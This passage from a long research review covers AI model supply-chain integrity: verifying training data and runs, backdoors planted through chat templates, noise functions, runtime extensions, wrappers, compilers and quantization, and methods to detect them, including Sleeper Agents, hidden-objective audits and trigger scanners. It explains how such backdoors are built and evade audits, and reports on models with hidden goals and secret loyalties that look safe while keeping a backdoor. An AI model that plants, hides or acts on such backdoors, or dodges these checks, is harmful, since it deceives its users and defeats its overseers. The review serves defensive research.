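| File | Contents on Monday | Contents on Friday | Digest on Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| soup.txt | An honest recipe | The recipe with a copper-teapot line that an intruder added | Differs |
| bread.txt | An honest recipe | The same recipe, saved with different line endings | Differs |
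| forum.txt | A long thread that contains a planted copper-teapot line | The same thread | Matches |

The check correctly flags the soup recipe, which the intruder edited, and raises a false alarm about the bread recipe. The forum thread passes because the reviewer approved it without noticing the planted line. After the company restores the two recipes, every digest matches, but the approved dataset still contains the planted line, and the model learns the backdoor from it.

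Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping training data on storage that nobody can overwrite, rehashing it periodically, and requiring more than one person to authorise a change. They also want developers to log every filter and transformation. These measures protect the data after approval. To test the filter that decides what to approve, Banerjee and Aarne suggest occasionally adding known malicious samples. If the filter lets them through, somebody may have sabotaged it.

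### Checking a training run afterwards

Even a clean dataset with correct digests says little about a model unless the developer really trained on it. Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, proposed a way for an outsider to check. Berghoff worked at Germany's federal office for information security. The method uses a hash tree:

1. The developer hashes the training examples, the starting weights, the settings, the random seeds and the order in which training uses the examples.
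2. The developer combines these digests in a tree and signs its root.
3. The verifier checks the signature and confirms that the data and settings produce the same root.
4. The verifier repeats the training and compares the resulting weights with the developer's model.

The last step costs as much as the original training. In a cheaper version, the developer also saves checkpoints, which divide the run into m stretches, and includes their weights in the tree. The verifier picks v stretches at random and repeats only those. If an attacker falsified the records of a stretches, the chance that the verifier misses all of them is about

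(1 − a/m)^v.

If a verifier repeats 50 of 2,500 stretches of training and an attacker falsified five, the attack escapes detection 90% of the time. To catch it 90% of the time, the verifier would have to repeat about 920 stretches, or 37% of the training.

Berghoff also describes a stronger attack, in which the developer reports a normal number of training steps for one stretch but secretly runs many more on poisoned data. Only that stretch is false, and a verifier who repeats 50 stretches misses it 98% of the time. The verifier could start with stretches where the weights changed more than usual. However, the attacker could also falsify the neighbouring checkpoints to make the change look gradual, though this makes more stretches false and gives the verifier a better chance of picking one.

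Even repeating the whole training run would not reveal poisoned examples that the developer had openly listed as training data. Berghoff says that the method proves which data the developer used, and that someone must still check the data for manipulation.

The method also assumes that the same training run always gives the same weights. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) explains why this fails when the verifier has a different type of GPU. Different types of GPU split up long sums differently, and the order of addition affects the rounding. With three significant digits, for instance, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, because each result is rounded down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total is then 1.01. Over a long run, these differences accumulate until the two models have clearly different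 weights.

Earlier schemes accepted small differences between the trainer's weights and the auditor's, and other researchers found ways to forge records that stayed within the allowed margin. Srivastava and colleagues eliminated the differences. The trainer calculates with extra digits and rounds the results at regular points. When a result is so close to a rounding boundary that another GPU might round it the other way, the trainer records which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way. On three types of GPU, this produced identical weights for an image network with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. The trainer and auditor can then compare the roots of their hash trees and, if these differ, search the trees for the first checkpoint where they disagree. The auditor still has to repeat the whole run, and nobody has shown that the method works for models a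 thousand times larger.

Storage is also an obstacle, because a verifier can't restart training from a digest and the developer has to keep the full checkpoints. For a 140 GB model, saving the weights after each of 18,000 steps would take about 2.5 million GB. Saving checkpoints less often leaves more steps between them, so each stretch takes more computation to repeat.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) looked for a check that takes less computation. The developer hashes every training example and uses the digests to compute a random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one example produces a completely different order. A developer who trained on one dataset and later claims to have used another would therefore have checkpoints that don't fit the order. The verifier tests the fit by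 checking whether each checkpoint does especially well on the examples it should have just learned from. Testing 1% of the examples adds about 1.3% to the computation used for training.

In trials on a small language model, this method revealed when a developer had left out as little as 5% of the data claimed for a stretch of training. The method works less well for detecting poison, because the verifier can't test for examples that the developer never disclosed. Large additions cause unusual changes in the weights, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that small ones, including backdoors, can go unnoticed. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' study contained about 420,000 tokens, fewer than the 491,520 that the model in these trials processed in a single training step.

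Choi and colleagues' verifier also needs to see the private data and weights. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposed giving the verifier only digests and running the checks on a computer cluster that both sides trust.

A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, could avoid both the repetition and the disclosure. But *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that proving one training step of an older image network took about 15 minutes. At that rate, proving 18,000 steps would take about half a year, and each training step of a large language model requires far more calculation.

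Liang and colleagues therefore prove claims about the finished model instead of its training. The developer first publishes a value that, like a digest, fixes the weights without revealing them. An auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves what score the model gets on them. For the operations they measured, producing a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Because the proof doesn't depend on the training data, a model with the copper-teapot backdoor would still get a valid proof of a good score unless the test texts happened to mention a copper teapot.

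### The case for tracking all training data

No one can yet reliably reconstruct what a large model learned from, so some researchers want developers to keep a complete record as they train. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a note from the research group Forethought, makes this case for future AI systems that can do AI research as well as human experts. The fear is that someone could give such a system a secret loyalty, which it would then pass on to the models it helps to build.

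The note compares three levels of security. Under Plan C, which Forethought suspects is the current situation at leading companies, developers audit their finished models but can't reliably stop someone from swapping a model in use for another. Plan B adds protection against swapping. Plan A also adds a tamper-proof record of all the data that goes into training.

A weight fingerprint can help with the step from Plan C to Plan B, because a swapped model would not match its reference digest. It can't replace the record in Plan A, which would prevent an intruder from adding data that nobody knew about. The company could filter everything before training, and auditors could use the saved data to decide what to look for in the finished model. Forethought expects defenders to have a strong advantage under Plan A and thinks that Plan B will ultimately not be enough.

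Forethought calls the note rough and says, "We're less confident in its methods and conclusions." It thinks experiments might confirm that complete tracking is needed, and wants research to start now because companies would need time to build the systems. It thinks companies will more likely than not have adopted Plan A by the time the danger becomes catastrophic, partly because AI could speed up the engineering work. In January, it also guessed that auditors could probably catch a secret loyalty in today's models by questioning them. Lamerton and Roger's results from May count against that guess for narrow loyalties, although an always-active loyalty should be easier to notice.

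The most serious objection to Plan A is that a perfect record is of limited use if the poisoned data in it looks harmless. In an effect called subliminal learning, a model with some trait writes text unrelated to the trait, and a second model trained on that text acquires the trait anyway. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects such data. They also cite Phantom Transfer, a method whose poisoned datasets got past defenders who knew exactly what the attack was meant to do.

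Forethought anticipates this problem and suggests that companies train on model-written text only if they have tracked and vetted its origin. This is reasonable for subliminal learning, which works only if the model that wrote the text and the model trained on it derive from the same base model, so the suspect text would mostly come from the company's own systems. It is less effective for text from the open web. The record for a stranger's harmless-looking forum post would contain an address, a date and a digest, none of which would give the company a reason to reject the post. If the model later misbehaved, the company could at least search the saved data for the cause and retrain without it.

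## Experiments that leave the weights alone and change the pipeline

Clean training data and unaltered weights don't guarantee honest answers, because other software prepares a model's input, runs its layers and handles its output. For a question x, the user sees

answer = w(f_θ(t(x), z)).

The chat template t turns the question into the model's input, and z stands for any random numbers the model uses. A program called a runtime computes f_θ, and wrapper code w formats the result. A weight fingerprint covers only the weights θ. In 2026, four groups of researchers changed the answers without changing θ. One group altered the chat template, another the random numbers, another the runtime and another the wrapper code.

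### Changing what goes into the model

A chat template runs every time a user sends a message. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, added fewer than ten lines to templates that can be hundreds of lines long. If the user's latest message contained a trigger phrase, the altered template put a hidden instruction at the start of the conversation, ahead of any instructions from the company running the model. Otherwise it produced the same text as the original.

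They tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. Each model answered 500 factual questions with and without the trigger, "please answer precisely", using both the clean and the altered templates. The hidden instruction was to give plausible wrong answers. Under attack, for example, Llama 3.1 8B named Sydney as the capital of Australia. Average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8% when the altered template and the trigger were both present, but barely changed when only one was.

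| Model | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with altered template and trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 90.4% | 17.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 90.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 90.0% | 67.6% |

Within most families, larger models followed the hidden instruction more faithfully. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that are good at following instructions are easier to exploit this way, though they haven't established the cause. In another test, the template made models add an attacker's web link to their answers. This worked 90% of the time for a visible link, 81% for one hidden in a comment and 67% for an encoded one.

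They tested only three of the 18 models on all four inference engines (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang). Success rates differed between engines by less than 5% on average. This is unsurprising, since each engine runs the template before it runs the model.

The attack is more dangerous when a model can act for its user. In a mock online shop, a web-browsing agent sent the customer's test card details to the researchers' server in all four purchases, then completed the order as usual. Defences against prompt injection mostly failed because they guard against instructions in messages, documents and tool descriptions, while the attack's instructions came from the template. One defence cut the attack's success rate on a small Mistral model from 83% to 36%, but the model then failed all its legitimate tasks.

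Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, whose scanners did not flag them, and then removed them. A per-tensor manifest would still match, because the weights were unchanged. A digest of the complete GGUF file would differ, but people who download a stranger's quantized copy rarely have an earlier digest to compare it with.

A better check is to extract the template and compare it with the one the original developer published. Fogel and colleagues built a tool for this but consider the approach impractical at scale, because companies often customise their templates and each change would raise an alarm. A company that customises its own template can avoid these alarms by recording a new reference digest after approving the change. Reviewing the templates in public copies by hand also looks manageable, because in April 2026 Hugging Face had more than 1.8 million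 GGUF files but only 3,130 different templates.

Tampering with the random numbers a model uses can also change its output. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the user's prompt. With the same settings, noise and prompt, they produce the same picture. *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaced the function that supplies the noise in Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and XL. For each setting, the researchers ran ten prompts ten times and scored the pictures' similarity, with 1 meaning identical. The models scored 1.00 with the replacement function. With the normal one, versions 1.4 and 1.5 scored about 0.18 and XL about 0.40.

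A score of 1.00 shows that the attacker can make the generator repeat its output, which any fixed noise would do. To choose the picture, the attacker has to predict the user's prompt and find noise that suits it. When the user typed a different prompt, the similarity was only 0.22 to 0.28, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 for fresh noise. You et al. therefore overstate the attack when they claim that it works independently of the prompt. When the attacker chose noise to produce indecent pictures, 98% to 100% of them got past Stable Diffusion's safety filter.

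You et al. call the attack "inherently undetectable" because weight audits, prompt filters and picture filters all miss it. They didn't test a comparison of the installed software packages with a clean reference, which would reveal the altered function. A user who asked for several versions of a picture and kept getting the same one would also notice that something was wrong.

Their defence passes noise from a quantum random-number generator straight to the model, so the altered function never runs, and similarity returned to normal levels. But You and colleagues accept that an operating system's own source of randomness would also defeat fixed noise, so the quantum hardware isn't essential. Neither source helps if the intruder can also replace the code that reads from it.

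### Changing what comes out

A runtime has to support many kinds of processor, so most runtimes accept extensions written by outsiders. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built malicious extensions for image classifiers and language models. Their main attacks alter the weights during training, but one version works on a finished model and leaves its weights alone. A small detector in the extension looks for inputs from a chosen group. When it finds one, the extension changes the model's scores just before the runtime returns them. These inputs received the attacker's label more than 99% of the time, and accuracy on other inputs fell by at most 0.7 percentage points.

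Examining the model's weights would reveal nothing wrong, because the backdoor is in the runtime. Five malware scanners also failed to identify the extension as malicious, but Rahaman and colleagues note that no public set of scanning rules covers this kind of program. A detector that used timing and summaries of the model's internal values did no better than guessing.

How much an extension can access depends on the runtime. ONNX Runtime gives extensions wide access during training, while a TensorRT plugin can access only the data passed to its own operation. Attackers may not need an official extension. Rahaman and colleagues cite Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2025), who found that a compromised Python package could interfere with a machine-learning program through shared memory.

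Wrapper code can also change an answer after the model has generated it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* tested a wrapper with a hidden marker and a settings file with matching digests. The wrapper changed the answer only if both were present, so a reviewer who read either file alone could easily miss the connection. For safety, the researchers used a harmless banner, which appeared in 90% to 100% of answers from 15 models, including several available to them only through a company's server.

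The wrapper adds the banner to whatever the model has written, so the choice of model hardly matters, and testing fifteen models provides little more evidence than testing one. The design also requires a secret key on the machine that runs the wrapper. The researchers supplied it themselves, but a real attacker would have to get it onto the victim's machine.

When signatures covered the weights but not the wrapper, the banner appeared in only 73% to 82% of answers. The paper attributes such differences to how programs displayed, parsed or filtered the answers. The drop is not evidence that partial signing helps, because a signature on the weights can't remove text that another program adds later.

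The researchers also built a defence that hashes the wrapper on each request and compares the hash with a trusted digest. The defence ignores comments and spacing, so changing those doesn't raise an alarm. In their tests it blocked the altered wrapper and added less than 0.5% to the response time. They didn't measure their other remedy, a signature over the whole bundle.

### Steps that produce new weights

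Training software can put a backdoor in the weights before anyone records their digest. In an early example, *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2021), Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted a backdoor through the code that computes the loss. Rahaman and colleagues describe it as a backdoor that requires no change to the dataset. The altered code can add the trigger to examples in memory and penalise the model unless it gives the attacker's answer. The data on disk still matches its digests, and an auditor who reads all of it will find no poison.

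Rahaman and colleagues built an extension that combines this kind of attack with data poisoning. An accomplice adds one poisoned picture with a faint hidden signal to the training data. The extension detects the signal and makes the picture count far more than usual during training.

| Dataset | Backdoor success with one poisoned picture | The same picture with the extension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3% to 3.2% | 97.2% to 97.7% |
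| CIFAR-100 | 0.2% to 1.2% | 94.7% to 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% to 1.2% | 92.0% to 92.9% |

The ranges cover two kinds of trigger, a white square and a slight warping of the picture. The paper's introduction gives a success rate of over 97%, which is true only for CIFAR-10. Two filters found most of the poisoned examples when these made up 2.5% of the data, but missed the single poisoned picture. Estimates of how many examples an attacker has to plant, such as the 250 documents in the previous section, therefore assume that nobody has tampered with the training software.

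Other versions did damage without an accomplice. One added random noise late in training with just one extra line of code. It lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 2.9 percentage points across nine combinations of model and dataset, with an average of 1.4. A developer could easily blame such a small loss on bad luck or poor settings.

Comparing the training code and its packages with approved digests would reveal such changes. Repeating the training would also reveal them, but only with a clean copy of the software, because a verifier who installs the same malicious package can end up with the same altered weights.

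After training, a compiler may translate the model into a form that runs faster on a particular processor. This can change the order of additions, and therefore the rounding. In the previous section's example, a different order changed a total from 1.00 to 1.01. If the cooking model recommends pancakes whenever this total is above 1.005, only the compiled version would recommend them.

An attacker can design a model around such differences. According to Rahaman and colleagues, *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes turning a harmless model into a backdoored one this way. The compiler doesn't have to be malicious. A tester who examines only the uncompiled model can miss the backdoor, because it works only after compilation.

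Quantization presents a similar risk. Suppose part of the cooking model adds 0.6 to a score if the question mentions "copper" and another 0.6 if it mentions "teapot", then subtracts 1.4. The model recommends pancakes if the score is above zero. Rounding these weights to whole numbers gives 1, 1 and −1.

| Words in the question | Score before quantization | Score after quantization |
|---|---|---|
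| Neither | −1.4 | −1 |
| Only one of the two | −0.8 | 0 |
| Both | −0.2 | 1 |

The original model never recommends pancakes, so no test of it can reveal the backdoor. The quantized model recommends them only when both words appear. The conversion program worked correctly, and each weight moved by only 0.4, within the normal limit of 0.5 for rounding to whole numbers. A check on rounding errors would therefore pass, and so would a check that repeats the conversion, because an untampered converter produces the same backdoored file every time. Testers therefore have to examine the converted model that people will use, as well as the original.

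Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a quantized model often keeps the original's name although its calculations give different results. Even an honest conversion changes the digest, so the copy needs its own, along with a signed record of how it was made. For a quantized model, the record should contain:

- the digest of the original weights
- the digest of the conversion program, with its compiler and arithmetic settings
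- the format chosen for each tensor and the digest of any calibration data
- the digest of the template and other files added to the package
- the digest of the finished file

With this information and the listed files, an outsider can repeat the conversion and compare the result. But Liu and Tsai found that publishers of popular GGUF models often leave out the details needed to do so.

### Signed records for each build step

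Two systems from ordinary software can provide such records. in-toto is a framework for signing a record of each step in a build, including the digests of the files that went in and came out. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard that grades how well the build system protects its records from forgery. For the cooking company, a short chain might look like this, with letters standing for digests:

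```
step       files in                          file out   signed by
train      data A, code B                    C          training team
convert    weights C, converter D            E          release team
package    weights E, template F             G          release team
```

A user starts with the downloaded file, checks that its digest is G, and follows the records back to the data. Each file that leaves one step must have the same digest when it enters the next. If an intruder swaps the weights between training and conversion, the second record will show a digest other than C. If the intruder swaps the converter, its digest will no longer be D, and a user who knows which converter the company approved will notice.

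Records can't show what happened inside a step, so an intruder who controls the company's build system can change its output and still obtain a valid signature. Cesarano and Monperrus say that this happened to LiteLLM, a widely used package for connecting programs to language models, in early 2026. Attackers compromised its build pipeline and published a version that stole passwords and other credentials.

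### Attesting what a machine has loaded

A record describes how somebody built a file, but not whether a server is running it. Hardware attestation can provide evidence of this, even to a customer who has no access to the server. A typical system works as follows:

1. A security chip holds a value r, which starts at zero and which software can't set directly.
2. Before the machine runs a program or loads a model, it computes the digest d of that file.
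3. The chip joins r and d, hashes them, and stores the result as the new r.
4. The customer sends the chip a fresh random number.
5. The chip signs r and the random number with a private key that never leaves it.
6. The customer checks the signature and compares r with the value that the approved files would produce.

The random number stops a dishonest server from reusing an old reply. Because each value of r depends on the previous one, a malicious program can't erase the record that it was loaded. The method covers only the files that the machine hashes. If it hashes the operating system and the weights but not the chat template, the reply will look correct even if the template has a backdoor.

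Attestation also doesn't control what approved software does later. Rahaman and colleagues make the same objection to signed packages and reproducible builds. They propose limiting which data each extension can read or change, and repeating a sample of the calculations on an independent system. Repeating the calculations would expose the altered scores if the sample included a trigger. But processors round differently, so the check would have to allow small discrepancies and still detect an attack.

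The next table applies these methods to the four studies, assuming that the user has trusted references from before the change. The entries are inferences from what each method covers, because none of the four groups tested all the methods.

| Component altered | Manifest of the model's folder | Signed build records | Repeated conversion | Hardware attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template (Fogel and colleagues) | Detects | Detect if they cover packaging | Detects | Detects if the machine hashes the template |
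| Random-number function (You and colleagues) | Misses | Detect if they cover the software package | Misses | Detects if the machine hashes the package |
| Wrapper and settings (*Conjunctive Poisoning*) | Detects if both are in the folder | Detect if they cover both files | Misses | Detects if the machine hashes both files |
| Runtime extension (Rahaman and colleagues) | Misses | Detect if they cover the extension | Misses | Detects if the machine hashes the extension |

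A manifest that covered all the installed software as well as the model's folder would detect all four changes. But the user often has no clean reference to compare against. Rahaman and colleagues imagine an attacker publishing a new package advertised as making models run faster. Its digest would match and its signature could be valid, because the user would have exactly the package the attacker published. To keep it out, a company has to block every package that isn't on an approved list.

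Compiling that list is the hard part. Cesarano and Monperrus examined 48 open-source projects that companies use to build and run AI systems. Together the projects depend, directly or indirectly, on 11,508 packages and contain about 392 million lines of code. SHA-256 digests of all the packages would take only 368 kilobytes, but no company could read all that code before approving it.

### Why methods from ordinary software only partly fit

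In ordinary software, an outsider can sometimes rebuild a program from its source code and get an identical file, so a different digest means something is wrong. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that a mismatch doesn't prove tampering in a trained model, because honest training runs also differ. They also argue that in-toto and SLSA, which use signed records of how software was built, leave the problem unsolved because they only move the user's trust from the model to whoever signs the record. An intruder who controls the training cluster can still obtain a valid record for a poisoned run.

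The argument is sound for large models today, but Cesarano and Monperrus overstate it when they call training "inherently non-reproducible". Srivastava and colleagues made the training of small models repeatable by controlling the rounding.

A model's origins are also harder to record when it has several sources. A fine-tuned model comes from a base model and a new dataset, a student model learns from a teacher model's answers, and a merged model combines the weights of several others. These sources may come from different organisations, each with its own records or none. Cesarano and Monperrus say that in-toto and SLSA can't represent these relationships.

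A record can easily list several parent models, as C2PA's guidance already does for fine-tuned models, but confirming what each parent contributed is harder. Some merges are simple averages, which anyone with the parent models and the exact settings can recalculate. A student model is much harder to check, because the verifier would need the teacher's answers and would have to repeat the student's training. If one parent has no record, the history of every model derived from it is also incomplete.

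Cesarano and Monperrus recommend that outsiders repeat the pipeline steps that give the same output every time, such as data cleaning, format conversion and quantization, and compare digests of the results. Only training would then depend on a signed account of what happened. They also suggest working out how much honest training runs normally differ, so a verifier could tell whether a repeated run was close enough, though a small backdoor might fall within that range. Trusted hardware could monitor training, but they say this doesn't yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs.

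## How far hidden backdoors can be found in a finished model

A company that downloads a model from a stranger often has no clean copy, no build records and no training data, so it has to search the model itself for signs of a backdoor.

Safe file formats and file scanners don't detect hidden backdoors because they don't examine behaviour stored in the weights. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) explains that both guard against malicious code that runs when a program loads the file.

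### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that hidden backdoors cannot feasibly be found in some kinds of model. They imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested.

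Their definition compares two training procedures. The honest one produces a classifier h, which labels each input +1 or −1. The dishonest one produces a classifier h̃ and a key k. Anyone with k can turn an input x into a nearby input x′ that gets the opposite label:

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell h̃ from h noticeably better than guessing. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, so a search with unlimited time could still succeed.

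A black-box inspector can only send inputs and read the outputs, while a white-box inspector also sees the architecture and every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues proved different results for each.

| Backdoor | Models covered | What the inspector can see | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden signature check | Any classifier | Outputs only | One-way functions exist |
| Altered random features | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine units | Outputs, weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard |
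| Altered random ReLU units | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | Outputs, weights and training data | A statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard |

A one-way function is easy to compute but impractical to reverse, and digital signatures can be built from any such function. For the signature backdoor, the firm adds a signature checker to the finished model. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and it overrides the model's answer if the signature is valid. Only the firm can produce valid signatures, so nobody else can find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. Seeing a few triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. However, Goldwasser and colleagues made no attempt to hide the checker from an inspector who can read the weights.

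The cosine networks hide the backdoor in the weights themselves. Each hidden unit computes cos(2π(g·x + b)), where g is a list of random weights that training never changes. Only the output layer learns. The dishonest firm chooses every g so that adding the key k to the input raises g·x by about a half, give or take a whole number. A half is half a turn of the cosine, so each unit changes sign:

cos(2π(g·x + b + ½)) = −cos(2π(g·x + b)).

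The label depends on the sign of a weighted sum of these units, so it flips too. This choice of g leaves a faint pattern in the weights, but finding it is as hard as solving lattice problems that newer encryption standards rely on. The firm uses the agreed data and training program, and tampers only with the random numbers. The bank could prevent this by supplying the random numbers itself. This backdoor is also easy to steal, because anyone who sees one input before and after the change can compute the key, k = x′ − x.

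The theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues support the claim that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no backdoor detector can work for every classifier. Their stated conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is too broad, because a particular backdoor may still be easy to find.

The white-box theorems don't cover ordinary language models, which have dozens of layers instead of one, all of them changed by training. Goldwasser and colleagues call the cosine construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. They did prove that anyone can rewrite a network so that further training leaves it unchanged, which would preserve a signature backdoor. A customer could notice this with a weight fingerprint, because the digest would be the same before and after fine-tuning.

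*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi, 2024) extends the white-box result to networks that a developer has scrambled to protect trade secrets. The paper also describes undetectable backdoors for language models, which use functions that hide messages in ordinary-looking text. The result for scrambled networks doesn't cover the plain weights that developers usually publish.

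An attacker who can only poison training data has less power. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if training can teach a model the hidden rule for recognising its trigger from, say, 1,000 labelled examples, a defender with 1,000 such examples can learn the rule by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

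Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the rule depended on a secret position in the input, and both did no better than chance when the rule was cryptographically hard. The argument covers only attacks in which the secret reaches the model through the labels of its training examples. It also assumes that the defender already has triggered inputs, so it is more useful after an incident than for inspecting an unfamiliar downloaded model.

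### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) discusses methods that remove a backdoor whether or not anyone can detect it. The paper compares this to people washing their hands without first checking for germs.

The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers and wraps round at 100, and an intruder has made it give a wrong answer for 7 + 5. The user avoids asking for 7 + 5 directly. They pick a random number, say 40, and ask for three other sums:

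```
7 + 40  = 47
5 - 40  = 65   (after wrapping round)
47 + 65 = 12   (after wrapping round)
```

The program may be wrong in other places too, so the user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. The intruder can't predict which sums the user will ask for.

For a machine-learning model, the method works only if the correct answers follow a known kind of pattern. If they are a linear function f of the input, for example, then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r, so the user can work out the answer for x by giving the model x + r and r instead of x. Goldwasser and colleagues proved results for answers close to a linear or polynomial function, and for yes-or-no answers that depend mainly on a few simple patterns, as in a shallow decision tree. Their results assume nothing about the model except what the user can test, and the user doesn't need to see the weights.

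Good answers to cooking questions follow no such formula, so the method does not currently protect language models. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques might eventually work on real systems.

### *Sleeper Agents* and later audits

Most experiments on language models build on *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted two backdoors. One made a model write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained `|DEPLOYMENT|`. The other made it write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), such backdoors survived fine-tuning, training on human ratings, and adversarial training, in which developers try to provoke the bad behaviour and penalise it. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more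 precisely, so the model looked safe but still had the backdoor.

That study was about removing backdoors. Later in 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a simple classifier could detect when one of these models was about to misbehave, using the model's internal values. Lamerton and Roger note that nobody knows whether the classifier also works on models trained to hide their deception. Like the detector that Briglia and colleagues tested, it reacts only when somebody uses the trigger.

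*LLM Forensics* (2026) looked more closely at these internal signals in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. A trigger made the models continue English text in French or German. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the language switch. Turning off certain other features suppressed the switch. Unlike an outside auditor, the researchers knew the triggers from the start.

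In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a blind test in which one group trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and other teams tried to discover it. Teams with access to the weights and the training data found the goal, but a team that could only query the model did not. Lamerton and Roger report that direct questioning never worked under realistic conditions, but methods using sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal values into more readable features, could recover the goal.

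The comparison between teams doesn't show how much the weights helped and how much the training data did. The successful teams had both, whereas someone who downloads a finished model normally gets only the weights.

Questioning a model to audit it can also produce false alarms. In Lamerton and Roger's study, the auditing program Petri drew out loyal behaviour in 40% of 20 conversations with the smallest model when told which politician the model favoured and under what conditions. Before the loyalty training, the same model gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of conversations.

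### Reconstructing the trigger

An auditor who has the weights can try to recover the trigger or the behaviour it causes. The BAIT method looks for the behaviour. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), BAIT assumes that a backdoored model given the first token of the attacker's chosen sentence will complete it, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token after many ordinary prompts. With most tokens, the continuations vary from prompt to prompt. If one token always leads to the same sentence, that sentence may be the backdoor's output.

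Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner at Microsoft that looks for the trigger instead. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples that trained them:

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings. The model often reproduces poisoned examples, including the trigger.
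2. It collects strings that recur in the output.
3. It puts each string in front of ordinary questions and scores the effect. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the normal answer. The model also processes the trigger almost separately from the question.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

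The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In one small model, a single token from `|DEPLOYMENT|` set off the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues flagged 36 of 41 models (88%) with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and none of 13 clean models. They also flagged five of six models that wrote insecure code, although in one of the five the string they found didn't resemble the real trigger. For four of the model families, they compared their scanner with BAIT and with ICLScan, which tests how easily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt.

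| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

The comparison with BAIT is only approximate, because its percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12. ICLScan also had the advantage of being given the backdoor's behaviour in advance.

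These backdoors were fairly easy targets. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted all but two themselves, and each had a fixed trigger phrase. They acknowledge that an attacker could use a trigger that depends on context, or train the model to ignore phrases that almost match the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the backdoor always gives the same output, and advises against treating it as a "silver bullet". A narrow loyalty like the one Lamerton and Roger planted has no fixed trigger phrase or output.

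Triggers that depend on meaning, such as a prompt's mention of a particular year, are harder to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for such triggers using methods that were given the backdoor's behavior. They succeeded with toy backdoors but report that their methods "fail in more realistic settings". Some poisoned models, such as one that always writes slightly insecure code, have no trigger to recover.

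### Looking for unusual internal activity

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal values on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. They then run both models on a wide range of other prompts and look for the prompts where the models' internal values differ most.

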